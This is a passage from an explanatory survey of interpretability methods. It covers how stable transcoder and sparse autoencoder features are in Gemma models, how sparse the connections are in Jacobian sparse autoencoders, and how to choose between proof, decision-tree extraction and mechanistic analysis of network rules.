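They also found that many transcoder features closely matched single units in the network. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity. The remaining features were less consistent between training runs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each, differing only in their random starting weights, just 22,000 features appeared in both. That is close to the number of units in the layer, which is 20,480 if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

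Transcoders can still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature that responded to the phrase for 76% of the two-word phrases they tested, while single units almost never did. Such phrases would make good conditions for rules. But a feature that disappears when someone retrains the transcoder may reflect the transcoder more than the network. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes more generally that researchers can't verify whether a feature is genuine without knowing the true features, which they don't know for ordinary language models.

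Features can also be hard to name. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights of two Gemma 2 models to work out which words each feature makes more likely. Only about a quarter of the features had words similar enough, and an effect concentrated enough, to suggest a clear meaning. That proportion depends on cut-offs Liu and Deng chose, and a feature that fails the test may still have a role, such as directing attention, though it would be hard to put into words as a condition.

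#### Connections between features

Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder does not encourage sparse connections. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) placed one autoencoder before an MLP block and another after it, and measured how strongly each active input feature affected each active output feature. With 32 active features on each side, each word has 1,024 possible connections, and ordinary autoencoders left these connections dense.

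Farnik and colleagues added a penalty on the total strength of the connections, which made far more of them negligible. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, and the features remained about as easy to interpret. Training the pair of autoencoders took roughly twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder. The penalty also worked much better on a trained language model than on a copy with random weights, which suggests that the model had acquired some sparse structure through training.

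The relation between the two sets of features was close to linear, so each connection has a fairly constant strength, like a weight. This is encouraging for rule extraction because the old methods all start from weights. But the experiments covered one block at a time, and the penalty acts on connections between features that are active together, so an output feature might still depend on very many input features over a whole body of text. Single units have the same problem, as seen in the language-model circuits that Arora and colleagues traced.

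### Choosing a route

Proof is worthwhile when a mistake would do serious harm and the inputs are a few measurable quantities, even if it covers only part of the input space. A controller for Thrun's robot arm could move only to settings that a proven rule classifies as safe, though it would lose some usable positions. However, the proof is only about the network, so if the network has learned the arm's geometry slightly wrong, a proven rule will be wrong in the same way.

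A tree like TREPAN's is usually the better choice for predicting what a network will do, because it is short and works with any network that can be queried. Its fidelity should be measured on the inputs that matter to the user. For anticipating failures, those are the inputs the network gets wrong, and the promoter tree agreed with the network on only 40% of them.

Only the second route can explain the mechanism, and it makes sense to begin it with the units, since they are exactly what the network uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend comparing learned features with the strongest units and focusing mainly on features that reappear after retraining. Researchers can then change a feature's activation and check whether the network responds as the proposed rule predicts. If they can train a new model, using sparse weights avoids much of this work. For an existing model, they can currently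 expect tested rules only for selected features, mostly in the early layers.
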